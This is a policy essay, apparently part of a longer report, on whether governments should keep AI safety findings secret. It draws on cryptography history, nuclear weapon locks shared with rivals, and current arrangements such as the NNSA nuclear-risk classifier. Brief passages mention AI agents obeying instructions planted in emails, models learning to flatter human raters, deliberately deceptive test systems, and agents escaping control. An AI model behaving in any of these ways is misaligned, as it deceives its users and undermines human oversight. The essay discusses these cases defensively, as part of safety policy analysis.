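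Moretti and colleagues found that some of the benefit of government-funded research crossed borders. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10% in other countries, private research in the same industry at home rose by between 1.5% and 9%. The estimate was lowest when they gave more weight to countries with similar incomes, and highest when they gave more weight to countries with similar technology. Research by foreign companies did not have this effect, and in some estimates it discouraged research by companies at home. They suggest the difference may arise because governments require publication more often or pay for more basic research.

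These results are good evidence that state research benefits countries other than the one that pays for it. They are weaker evidence about secrecy, because the cross-border estimates cover all government-funded research, including civilian work, and do not separate open projects from classified ones. The estimates also measure research spending, which a company may increase either because it has learned something from abroad or because a foreign competitor has become a greater threat. But the study also found productivity gains abroad, which suggests that at least some useful knowledge spread.

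### Two secrets in cryptography

Cryptography is the closest historical parallel to AI safety. The same knowledge protects armies, banks and private citizens, and governments, companies and universities all work on it. In two cases, both the secret discovery and the public rediscovery have known dates.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. Public-key encryption removed that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. Academics in the United States, who knew nothing of this work, published the same ideas a few years later.

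The other secret was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences carry through to the coded text. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key from patterns in the output. IBM's researchers found the method while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. The NSA already knew of the method, and IBM agreed to keep it secret.

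| Discovery | In secret | In public | Delay | When the secret work came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years | December 1997 |
| A method based on multiplying large primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | Almost 4 years | December 1997 |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years | December 1997 |
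| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 (the NSA earlier) | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

If academics had not rediscovered public-key encryption, the world might have waited almost 28 years for it, until GCHQ disclosed James Ellis's work in late 1997. The rediscovery cut the wait to seven years, and few people would have used the technique in that time because computers were slow and the internet hardly existed. Britain probably lost the most, because GCHQ saw little immediate use for the idea while American researchers patented their versions and founded companies on them.

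Secrecy about differential cryptanalysis harmed cipher designers elsewhere more than it harmed users of DES, who had some protection because IBM had designed DES to resist the attack. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a fast cipher called FEAL, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later broke several versions of it with the rediscovered method. For up to 16 years, anyone who designed a cipher without knowing of the attack risked making one that the NSA could break.

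For the NSA, that risk to others was the purpose of the secrecy. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in 1994 that publishing the design principles would have revealed a powerful technique that worked against many ciphers, and would have reduced the United States' lead. Keeping a general method for defeating AI safeguards secret would likewise give a state an advantage by leaving foreign developers unable to defend themselves.

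The two cases also show that the time needed for rediscovery can vary widely. The need for a better way to share keys was clear to anyone who thought about computer networks, and several people were working on it by the mid-1970s. Differential cryptanalysis took much longer to rediscover, even though DES was public from the start and outsiders had good reason to attack it. Few researchers worked on cryptography in the open, and none of them knew such a method existed.

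### The dispute over academic papers

When academics began to publish on cryptography, the NSA worried about losing its lead. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society to warn that a planned conference might break weapons export rules. The next year the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it after the university protested.

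Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked for a way to review papers before publication. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send their papers to the NSA, which could ask them to change a paper or hold it back, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restrictions were unnecessary and would damage research.

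Some authors took part, and most cryptography papers continued to appear. Later attempts at control worked badly. In early 1987 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a method by Shamir and two colleagues for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They worked in Israel and had already presented the method abroad. The order lasted only a few days. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast ciphers, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

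Voluntary review therefore hardly harmed the field, but it did little to keep knowledge from foreigners once capable researchers worked in several countries. AI safety research is at least as international today. A review system could still delay an unusually dangerous paper if its authors agreed and nobody else was about to publish the same thing.

### Effects on the state that keeps the secret

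The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz drew a bolder conclusion from Inman's campaign in his essay "The Weapon of Openness" (1989). He noted that the NSA feared a handful of academics would show other countries that their own codes were weak. The agency evidently believed that those countries' secret programmes would miss what a small open group could find. Kantrowitz asked why, if that were true, the NSA's own secret programme would not have the same weakness.

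Kantrowitz thought secrecy harms technical work by protecting mistakes. Researchers can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful, but some errors are "cherished" because an important person's reputation or budget depends on them. In open science, critics attack these errors at meetings and in journals. A secret project has few outside critics, so the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side usually wins. Ambitious projects suffer most because they tend to need several changes of direction.

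Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy encourages waste and corruption. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz took these forbidden uses as a description of how officials use secrecy. He thought the damage builds up over years, so secrecy can still bring short-term successes. He was convinced that the United States would have had quite different results in the Second World War if it had entered the war with a long-established secrecy system. If he was right, the Manhattan Project may have succeeded partly because it recruited scientists used to open research and finished within a few years.

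Critics of the essay accept that secrecy does these harms but doubt that the harms keep growing. The NSA, DARPA and the defence contractors did secret work for decades, and their results in the 1980s do not look dramatically worse than those in the 1950s. If the harm is roughly constant, a state can keep its research secret for as long as the advantage outweighs it. Critics also point out that companies develop products in secret without collapsing, and that Kantrowitz gave few examples. Some prefer selective disclosure, which means sharing each finding only with people who will use it well.

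The history of cryptography offers evidence both for and against Kantrowitz's theory that secrecy weakens the agencies that rely on it. GCHQ discovered public-key encryption first but did little with it, while outsiders quickly built an industry on it. But the NSA was ahead on differential cryptanalysis for at least 16 years, long after the theory predicts that secrecy would have weakened the agency. Kantrowitz's explanation of how errors survive under secrecy is more convincing than his claim that secret institutions steadily decline.

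Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy can help a state find radical ideas. They distinguish between external secrecy, which keeps information from foreigners, and internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues and superiors. Agencies that practise external secrecy usually need some internal secrecy too, because anyone who knows a secret may leak it.

Their model has a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who must decide whether to develop it. A pilot study has a political cost k, for example because it looks wasteful or uses questionable methods. Putting the finished project into use has a further cost, c. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, and the other person bears only a share x. The chance that the pilot gives good enough results is λ, and v is the project's expected value if it does. If the two people have the same costs, a manager in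 an open agency approves the pilot when

λ × (v − c) > k,

and a researcher in a secret agency runs it without asking when

λ × (v − xc) > k.

Suppose that λ is 0.3, v is 10, c is 4, k is 2 and x is one-quarter. The manager expects 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 from the pilot, which is less than its cost of 2, so he refuses. The researcher would bear only a quarter of the later cost, so she expects 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and goes ahead. The manager would not check on her even if checking were free, because he bears only 0.5 of the pilot's cost and still expects to gain 1.8.

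The lack of oversight that worries Kantrowitz therefore makes both bold and terrible research possible. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, and MKULTRA, in which the CIA tried to find ways to control people's minds.

The model gives little reason to make most AI safety research secret, since a manager takes no great political risk by approving, for example, a new way to measure an AI system's uncertainty. Secrecy might help with more controversial work, such as building a deliberately deceptive AI system to see whether tests can catch it, but AI companies and academics already do this in public. The model is also about whether the state makes a discovery. Even if secrecy leads to one, developers abroad benefit only once they learn of it.

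### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

The 40% loss in the peacetime patent study applies only to the lines of research that secrecy affected, and most AI safety research is not secret. If states withheld 5% of the field's findings, and each secret finding reduced later work in its line of research by 40%, the field as a whole would lose 2% of its later work. If a state took over frontier development and half of all findings became secret, the loss would be 20%. These figures treat all findings as equally useful. If the secret ones were among the best in the field, the losses could be considerably larger, as they were for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers.

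Patent secrecy also gives firms a financial reason to leave a field, because a firm under a secrecy order gets no patent and may be unable to sell its product. AI secrecy mostly does not have this effect, since AI safety researchers seldom depend on patents. But many of them need publications to advance their careers, and a government that stops them from publishing may drive them into other subjects.

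Delays matter more in AI. Patent secrecy orders of less than a year did no measurable harm, because the inventions would not have become public sooner anyway. AI researchers often post papers within weeks of finishing them, so even brief secrecy delays publication. An inventor of radar antennas might have tolerated a three-year delay, but in AI it would outlast several generations of models.

How much secrecy slows progress also depends on what states withhold. Public American programmes have mostly withheld only the weaknesses of particular military systems, and this secrecy should slow progress far less than the patent studies suggest. Those studies are a better guide to what would happen if states began to withhold training methods or tools for inspecting models.

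### The speed of rediscovery

AI researchers often reach the same result at nearly the same time. In September 2023, a small group outside the large companies published a way to use sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work about three weeks later. If either group had kept its results secret, the rest of the field would have lost very little.

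However, both groups had started from the same published ideas about how models store information. If those ideas had been classified, both might have made less progress. Quick rediscovery therefore depends on other research in the field staying public, and each additional result kept secret makes the next one harder to rediscover.

Developers can also copy capabilities quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing its training details. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper describing its own method. But DeepSeek knew that such a model was possible and could see how OpenAI's product behaved. Outsiders may not know that a classified safety method exists, so rediscovering it could take as long as it took to rediscover differential cryptanalysis.

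The delay caused by secrecy depends heavily on how many teams elsewhere are searching for the same method. Suppose one team working alone would need ten years on average to rediscover it, with the same chance of success each month. With ten such teams working independently, the average wait for the first success is one year. With 100 teams, it is about five weeks. If the secret project hires away three of the ten teams, the average wait rises from 12 months to 17. A state can therefore lengthen the delay both by withholding a method and by employing people who might have rediscovered it.

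AI systems now do part of this research, which is like adding more teams. In 2026, two AI companies separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption within months of each other. Human experts took at least 16 years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. These were different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to expect that secret findings will be rediscovered sooner in future.

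AI will not speed up research equally for all developers. If it makes a rich laboratory's search ten times as fast, the ten-year wait in the example falls to one year. A small company that can afford only a doubling still waits five years, unless someone publishes the answer first. AI research systems also learn from published work, so a paper that a state withholds is missing from what they learn as well as from what human researchers read.

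## When states shared nuclear safety technology with rivals

Governments have occasionally helped a rival make its most dangerous technology safer. The best-documented case is that of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States developed these locks in secret and generally wanted other nuclear powers to have something like them, but over about forty years it treated the Soviet Union, France, China, Russia and Pakistan quite differently from one another.

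### How the locks work

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. An American inspection team reportedly found a plane on a runway with live nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. According to the National Security Archive, American officials wanted permissive action links (PALs), which are locks on nuclear weapons, to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit the locks.

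A 1961 design put a small decoder deep inside the weapon. Its switch kept the arming circuits disconnected until the right code arrived through a cable. Early electronic locks took a code of about four digits, which allows 10,000 combinations. Later ones took up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

A thief might also ignore the code and rewire the weapon around the lock. To prevent this, designers placed later locks deeper inside the weapon and surrounded them with a skin that would ruin the weapon if anyone pierced it. This made the locks harder to share than a simple switch, because an engineer could not fully describe them without discussing the bomb's design.

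The United States had an interest in the Soviet Union putting locks on its nuclear weapons, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a nuclear war. Sharing the locks seemed to carry little risk because they add nothing to a bomb's explosive power. They do have some military value, however. American commanders resisted these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), until they saw that locked weapons could be spread out more freely in a crisis, which made them harder for an enemy to destroy.

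### What the United States shared and withheld

American officials shared the idea of electronic locks for nuclear weapons, called permissive action links (PALs), with the Soviet Union but kept the engineering secret. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. American scientists also raised the subject in informal talks with Soviet colleagues. A country that could build its own missiles could work out the circuits itself. What the Soviets did with the idea is less clear. When Americans approached them about PALs in 1971, they showed no interest and said they relied on people watching other people. A former Soviet general later implied that the country did have technical controls at some point.

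France secretly received more detailed help. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote to President Nixon in March 1971 about three kinds of possible aid: advanced computers, help with ballistic missiles, and nuclear safety. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the programme in 1989 and dated it to 1973, but History News Network reports that it began in 1970–71, according to declassified documents. Safety was only part of the aim, because Nixon's government believed that a more effective French nuclear force was in America's interest.

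American law restricted what officials could tell the French about weapon design. Officials got around this with "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the wrong track. Tertrais says in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that the documents confirm this procedure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, Ullman wrote that the exchanges mostly avoided the actual design of weapons, whereas the United States routinely exchanged designs with Britain.

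Washington could not really supervise these conversations. Former officials admitted to Ullman in interviews that nobody could be sure what American scientists said at meals with the French after getting permission to talk to them. The historian William Burr cites these interviews in a passage that the blogger Pete (2020) reproduces.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States feared that Russia would lose control of weapons, nuclear material or unpaid scientists. It supplied armoured blankets and safer rail cars for moving warheads, and helped Russia guard and count its nuclear material. A 1994 agreement let the two countries' weapons laboratories exchange unclassified technical information on warhead safety and security, while each side kept its warhead designs secret.

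Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, received American security equipment and training but not permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and courses for Pakistani staff. American lawyers worried that sharing PALs would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. The Pakistanis also did not want Americans near their warheads and suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". They developed their own controls instead.

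In the early 1980s, China asked the United States for nuclear weapon locks. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought the request back to Washington after visiting China's nuclear test site. The Department of Energy refused, also citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal reason looks weaker than it did for Pakistan, because the treaty counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested one in 1964.

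### Ding's explanation

The usual explanations for such decisions are that voters and legislators may punish a government for helping an enemy, and that the help may improve the enemy's weapons or spread to other countries. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that these explanations don't account for every case. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when helping Moscow was especially awkward. Yet the United States withheld PALs from China in the 1990s, when relations were much better than they had been with the Soviet Union in 1962, and from Pakistan after 2001, when the two countries were partners against al-Qaeda.

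Ding argues that the technology itself matters. A government can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea, and the other country's engineers can work out how to build it. A complex device also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts cannot fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins documented this in the early 1970s. None of the laboratories he studied managed to build a certain type of laser from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one working.

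Passing on tacit knowledge about a modern PAL requires experts from both countries to work together, ask questions and discuss particular weapons. Either side could let a secret slip or use the meetings to spy, so each needs to trust the other to stay within agreed limits. Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier scientific cooperation.

He tests the argument on four cases, using archives and interviews with people in senior positions.

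| Case | Technology | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |

It would count against his argument if a government had successfully transferred a complex lock to a country whose scientists it barely knew, or if two laboratories with years of close cooperation had failed to share one for technical reasons. It would also count against him if private records showed that officials had a workable way to share the technology and refused only because they feared Congress.

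Four cases, all with the same country giving the help, can't rule out the older explanations. Russia differed from China in more than the amount of scientific contact. By Hecker's count, the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45, so American experts could talk to the Russians as equals, with less risk of teaching them something new about weapons. Proliferation risk could therefore also explain why Russia got more help. Ding's argument is strongest on the Soviet case, which political cost explains poorly. But that case is about whether the Americans shared the idea, and is weak evidence about whether the Soviets used it.

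Scientific contact also depends partly on politics, since governments decide which foreign scientists may visit their laboratories. If a government forbids contact for political reasons and trust then fails to develop, as happened with China, politics and the lack of trust are each part of the explanation.

### Cooperation with China's weapons laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and negotiated with the Chinese himself. In his account, he gives politics more weight than Ding does and shows how much contact there was before the relationship ended.

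Chinese scientists first toured Los Alamos in July 1978. Some later spent long periods there doing basic physics, and from 1984 Chinese specialists trained at American laboratories in safeguards, the methods for tracking nuclear material. Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, reports that by the late 1980s Chinese safety and security specialists were spending months or years at American institutions. They then took senior posts at home and introduced American practices. Tacit knowledge usually spreads this way, and the approach seems to have worked in civilian nuclear power.

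China's weapons scientists were interested too, and in 1990 they let a group from Los Alamos, including intelligence specialists, visit their test site and several weapons facilities. According to Pan, the Americans learned enough about the geology and depth of the test tunnels to estimate the power of Chinese bombs more accurately. Helping a rival with safety can therefore give a state information it could hardly get otherwise.

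In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy on what they had learned. They concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling for safety. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a bomb's conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are hard to set off by fire or impact. Hecker and his colleagues suggested that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia.

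Hecker wanted a programme like the one with Russia. It would begin with basic science to build trust, and include weapon safety, in which his Chinese hosts had expressed particular interest. But the State Department limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards. Six government bodies supervised the contacts because most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories lost the close ties they had begun to form with Chinese weapons designers. The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration of ways to protect nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998, twenty years after the first visit to Los Alamos.

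The following year, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for America's most advanced nuclear warheads, newspapers pointed to Los Alamos, and China broke off contact with the American laboratories. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret design information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety and control before giving them up. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos.

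Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the Department of Energy to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the George W. Bush administration could accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had suggested that only China gained. The Obama administration did not sign such a letter either. The obstacle seems to have been more political than technical, which fits poorly with Ding's theory, although this happened after the period he studied.

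Civilian cooperation recovered, and before the 2008 Olympics American laboratories helped China protect 11 facilities with large stocks of radioactive material. But in 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, reports that rivalry has derailed official talks on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met outside Beijing in July 2026.

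China eventually made its weapons safer despite the American refusal to help. In July 1996 it tested a device with the less sensitive explosives, during a series of tests that also made its warheads smaller and lighter. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020. Published Russian sources describe that work as mostly about weapons science, with little on safety or security. Russia was apparently less interested in these two subjects, which Americans cared about most.

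Hecker's account also points to a risk in sharing tacit knowledge. He believes China was less interested in particular American secrets than in learning how American laboratories trained people, checked computer models against experiments and organised research. These skills remain useful after facts about a particular weapon go out of date. Visitors who learn how to do careful safety research can use the same habits to build better weapons, and security officers cannot prevent this by removing secrets from the visitors' notes.

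### Which AI safety findings need working contact

Some AI safety findings are like the early locks in that a capable team needs only a short description to use them. Warnings are the clearest example. When CAISI reported that AI agents would obey instructions planted in an email, any developer could write such an email and test its own agent the same day. Simple rules, such as keeping some test questions secret or requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes data, are also easy to pass on. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to make a team look for a way to do it, as it was for DeepSeek when OpenAI released a reasoning model without explaining how it worked.

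Other findings are easy to describe but hard to use. A researcher can explain in a paragraph how to train a model on human feedback, but a new team would still have to learn how to instruct the people who compare the answers and how to notice that the model has learned to flatter them. Tests for dangerous abilities also depend on the tester's skill. If an inexperienced tester fails to get a model to plan a cyberattack, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly. A developer who has only the written procedure could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

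Findings are hardest to share when they depend on both technical skill and secret knowledge. Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons agency produced a nuclear-risk filter. Building it required people who understood the model and people with security clearances who could recognise a dangerous answer. Another country could not reproduce the filter from a short summary. Either its own weapons experts would have to work with a developer, or the Americans would have to discuss which answers they consider dangerous.

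Tacit knowledge therefore limits what publication can achieve. In the earlier inequality, u × r × L > s, the need for it lowers u, the share of foreign developers who adopt the method. Suppose 20% would adopt it with only a paper to work from, and 50% would if they also had visits and joint work. With the invented figures used before (r = 0.01 and L = $1 trillion), the home country gains $2 billion from publication alone and $5 billion from publication with working contact. The contact is worth having only if it adds less than $3 billion to the harm to security. For a warning, contact would add little to u, so there is no reason to take the added security risk.

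The developers who need the most help gain the least from a short description. A large Chinese laboratory can turn a hint into a working safeguard, much as Soviet engineers could have done with the lock, but a company with ten engineers may need someone to show it how. Such a company is also a much smaller military threat, so working directly with it may often be safer and more useful than working directly with the strongest rival.

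RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the PAL case and recommends caution. It notes that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical subjects with China and instead discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. This would protect American secrets, but if Ding is right, it would also leave the complex safety methods unshared unless those discussions built enough trust for technical work later.

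States can go further than discussing procedures without handing over a method. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains how Stanford University's workshops with Chinese nuclear experts, held from 2014 to 2020, avoided giving away technology. The two sides worked out how terrorists might attack and what a good defence would have to do, but largely left each country to build its own. AI researchers could similarly compare the ways an agent might escape control and the conditions a safeguard should meet. The Stanford organisers chose this approach partly because China could already build whatever it considered essential, so the approach would suit large AI developers better than small ones.

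### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Only states make nuclear weapons, and in most of these episodes officials could decide what their own laboratories would share. But companies make most advanced AI, so a government that wants to teach a rival how to run a safety test may lack the skill, and a company that has it may refuse to help a competitor. Persuading a foreign government is also not enough if the developers there answer to customers and investors.

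Tacit knowledge also spreads between AI companies when engineers change jobs, without the government approval that visits between weapons laboratories need. Much of an AI safety method can exist as software, and published code will run on another computer straight away, whereas a builder with a drawing of a lock still has years of engineering to do. AI programming tools can fill in some of what the paper and the code leave out. Tacit knowledge is therefore probably a smaller obstacle in AI than in weapons design, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

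Safety and capability were easier to separate in nuclear weapons than they are in AI. A lock made a weapon more controllable and somewhat easier to deploy, but it did not make the explosion more powerful. The comparison therefore fits warnings, filters and control procedures better than training methods, which often make AI more capable as well as safer. Pakistan's suspicion of hidden switches is also relevant to AI, because a foreign army would have good reason to distrust American safety software for its AI systems unless its own experts could inspect the code.

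AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons technology. PALs were useful for decades, so a country that got one ten years late still benefited. Los Alamos and its Chinese counterparts took twenty years to get from a first visit to a joint demonstration on a fairly uncontroversial subject. AI developers would replace their models many times in that period, so contact between countries can help with a complex safety method only if it begins before the method exists.

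## Ways to share safety findings while keeping secrets

A government with a sensitive safety finding can release part of it, share it with only some people, or release it later. Governments and companies have tried versions of all three. Some of these arrangements help developers in rival states, while others help only allies or domestic firms.

### Publishing the method and withholding the system

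Encryption standards are the best precedent. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to DES. They submitted 15 designs and attacked one another's entries in public, and in 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects most financial transactions. Since 2003 the US government has also allowed it for Top Secret information. Programmers in China can use AES as freely as those in the United States. Publishing the design does not expose anyone's messages, because their secrecy depends on a key that each user can change.

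AI companies sometimes publish their methods while restricting access to the system. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it gave direct access only to vetted people and organisations, but it described its tests in a public document of more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a score of 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average 0.22. It also explains why Anthropic has come to doubt another test, in which a model designs DNA fragments that assemble into a virus and evade the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The test's automatic grader may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that might. A Chinese laboratory that uses the same test can act on this warning without access to Mythos.

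Outsiders cannot repeat tests on a model they cannot use, so they have to trust the company's results. The method may also be of little use without the withheld data. For example, a paper on how to train a filter is little help to a developer who has no examples of the requests it should block.

### Unclassified summaries

Officials can also write a version of a classified result that leaves out the secret facts. Executive Order 14409 commits the government to sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", which will require such summaries, at least for developers without clearances.

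Many public warnings are too general to be very useful. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could soon accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Industry summaries can also be too general. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, spent a year studying nuclear security with outside experts. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises the findings at a high level, including the risk that AI could help people steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Developers in any country can read both warnings, but they still have to work out what to fix.

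A better summary would name the type of weakness, the types of system that have it and a countermeasure. An agency could announce that AI agents obey instructions hidden in emails and that a person should approve every payment, without releasing the most effective wording for those instructions or the names of the military systems it tested. This would help hospitals in a rival country almost as much as American ones. Readers still could not check the summary against the classified original.

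### A filter built from nuclear secrets

Secret knowledge can also go into a tool that people use without learning the secret. The best-documented case in AI is the nuclear-risk filter that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

1. NNSA staff spent a year on their secret tests of Claude.
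2. The NNSA then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
4. Anthropic generated artificial conversations to test the classifier, so that it did not have to show the government its customers' data. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

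The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, the classifier would have missed about 11 of 219 harmful prompts and labeled all 81 harmless ones correctly.

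A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is weak evidence about false alarms, since the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Suppose customers have a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 harmful ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic saw false alarms in real use when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

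According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance" from its tests of AI models for nuclear risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum so they could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It is unclear whether any have done so.

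A Chinese company could copy the procedure with help from China's own weapons experts, but the NNSA is unlikely to give it the list. A company in Brazil has no domestic nuclear weapons agency to ask. According to CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?*, output filtering is also extremely difficult for models whose weights are public, because the developer no longer controls how people run them. Someone who wants help with a bomb can therefore turn to an unfiltered model, so the classifier protects the world less than its accuracy suggests.

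Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the project "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarises her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect. But a model might assemble a dangerous answer from public facts. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. Khlaaf's objection is stronger as a complaint about evidence, because outsiders cannot see the test results that would show whether Claude needed the classifier.

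Politics can also disrupt a safeguard that depends on one company and one agency. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Such a dispute does not disable a finished classifier, but it could stop the NNSA from updating the list. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks, so readers cannot tell from it whether the joint testing continued.

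### Sharing within a group

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In a joint exercise in 2025, several institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. They published the results, so Chinese developers could use them too.

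This work was not especially sensitive, but sharing secret results becomes riskier as more members take part. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is about 4% with two members and 18% with ten. Members therefore have reason to limit riskier exchanges to two or three close allies. The American and British institutes, for example, both tested Claude Opus 4.6. A developer in Kenya may gain little from its government's membership if the whole network sees only the least sensitive material.

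The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Major laboratories share the virology test through the forum, which lets competitors compare their models on the same questions without revealing those questions to potential attackers. However, a Chinese company outside the forum has to find or write its own test.

INTELSAT is an older example of a club that separated a useful service from its most dangerous part. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded it in 1964, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. American and British engineers taught other members how to build ground stations. Control of launches stayed centralised because countries could convert satellite launch sites for ballistic missiles. Poorer countries got telephone and television links without learning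 how to launch satellites. The separation was imperfect, because ground stations could also carry military messages. For that reason, the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected in 1972 to selling one to China.

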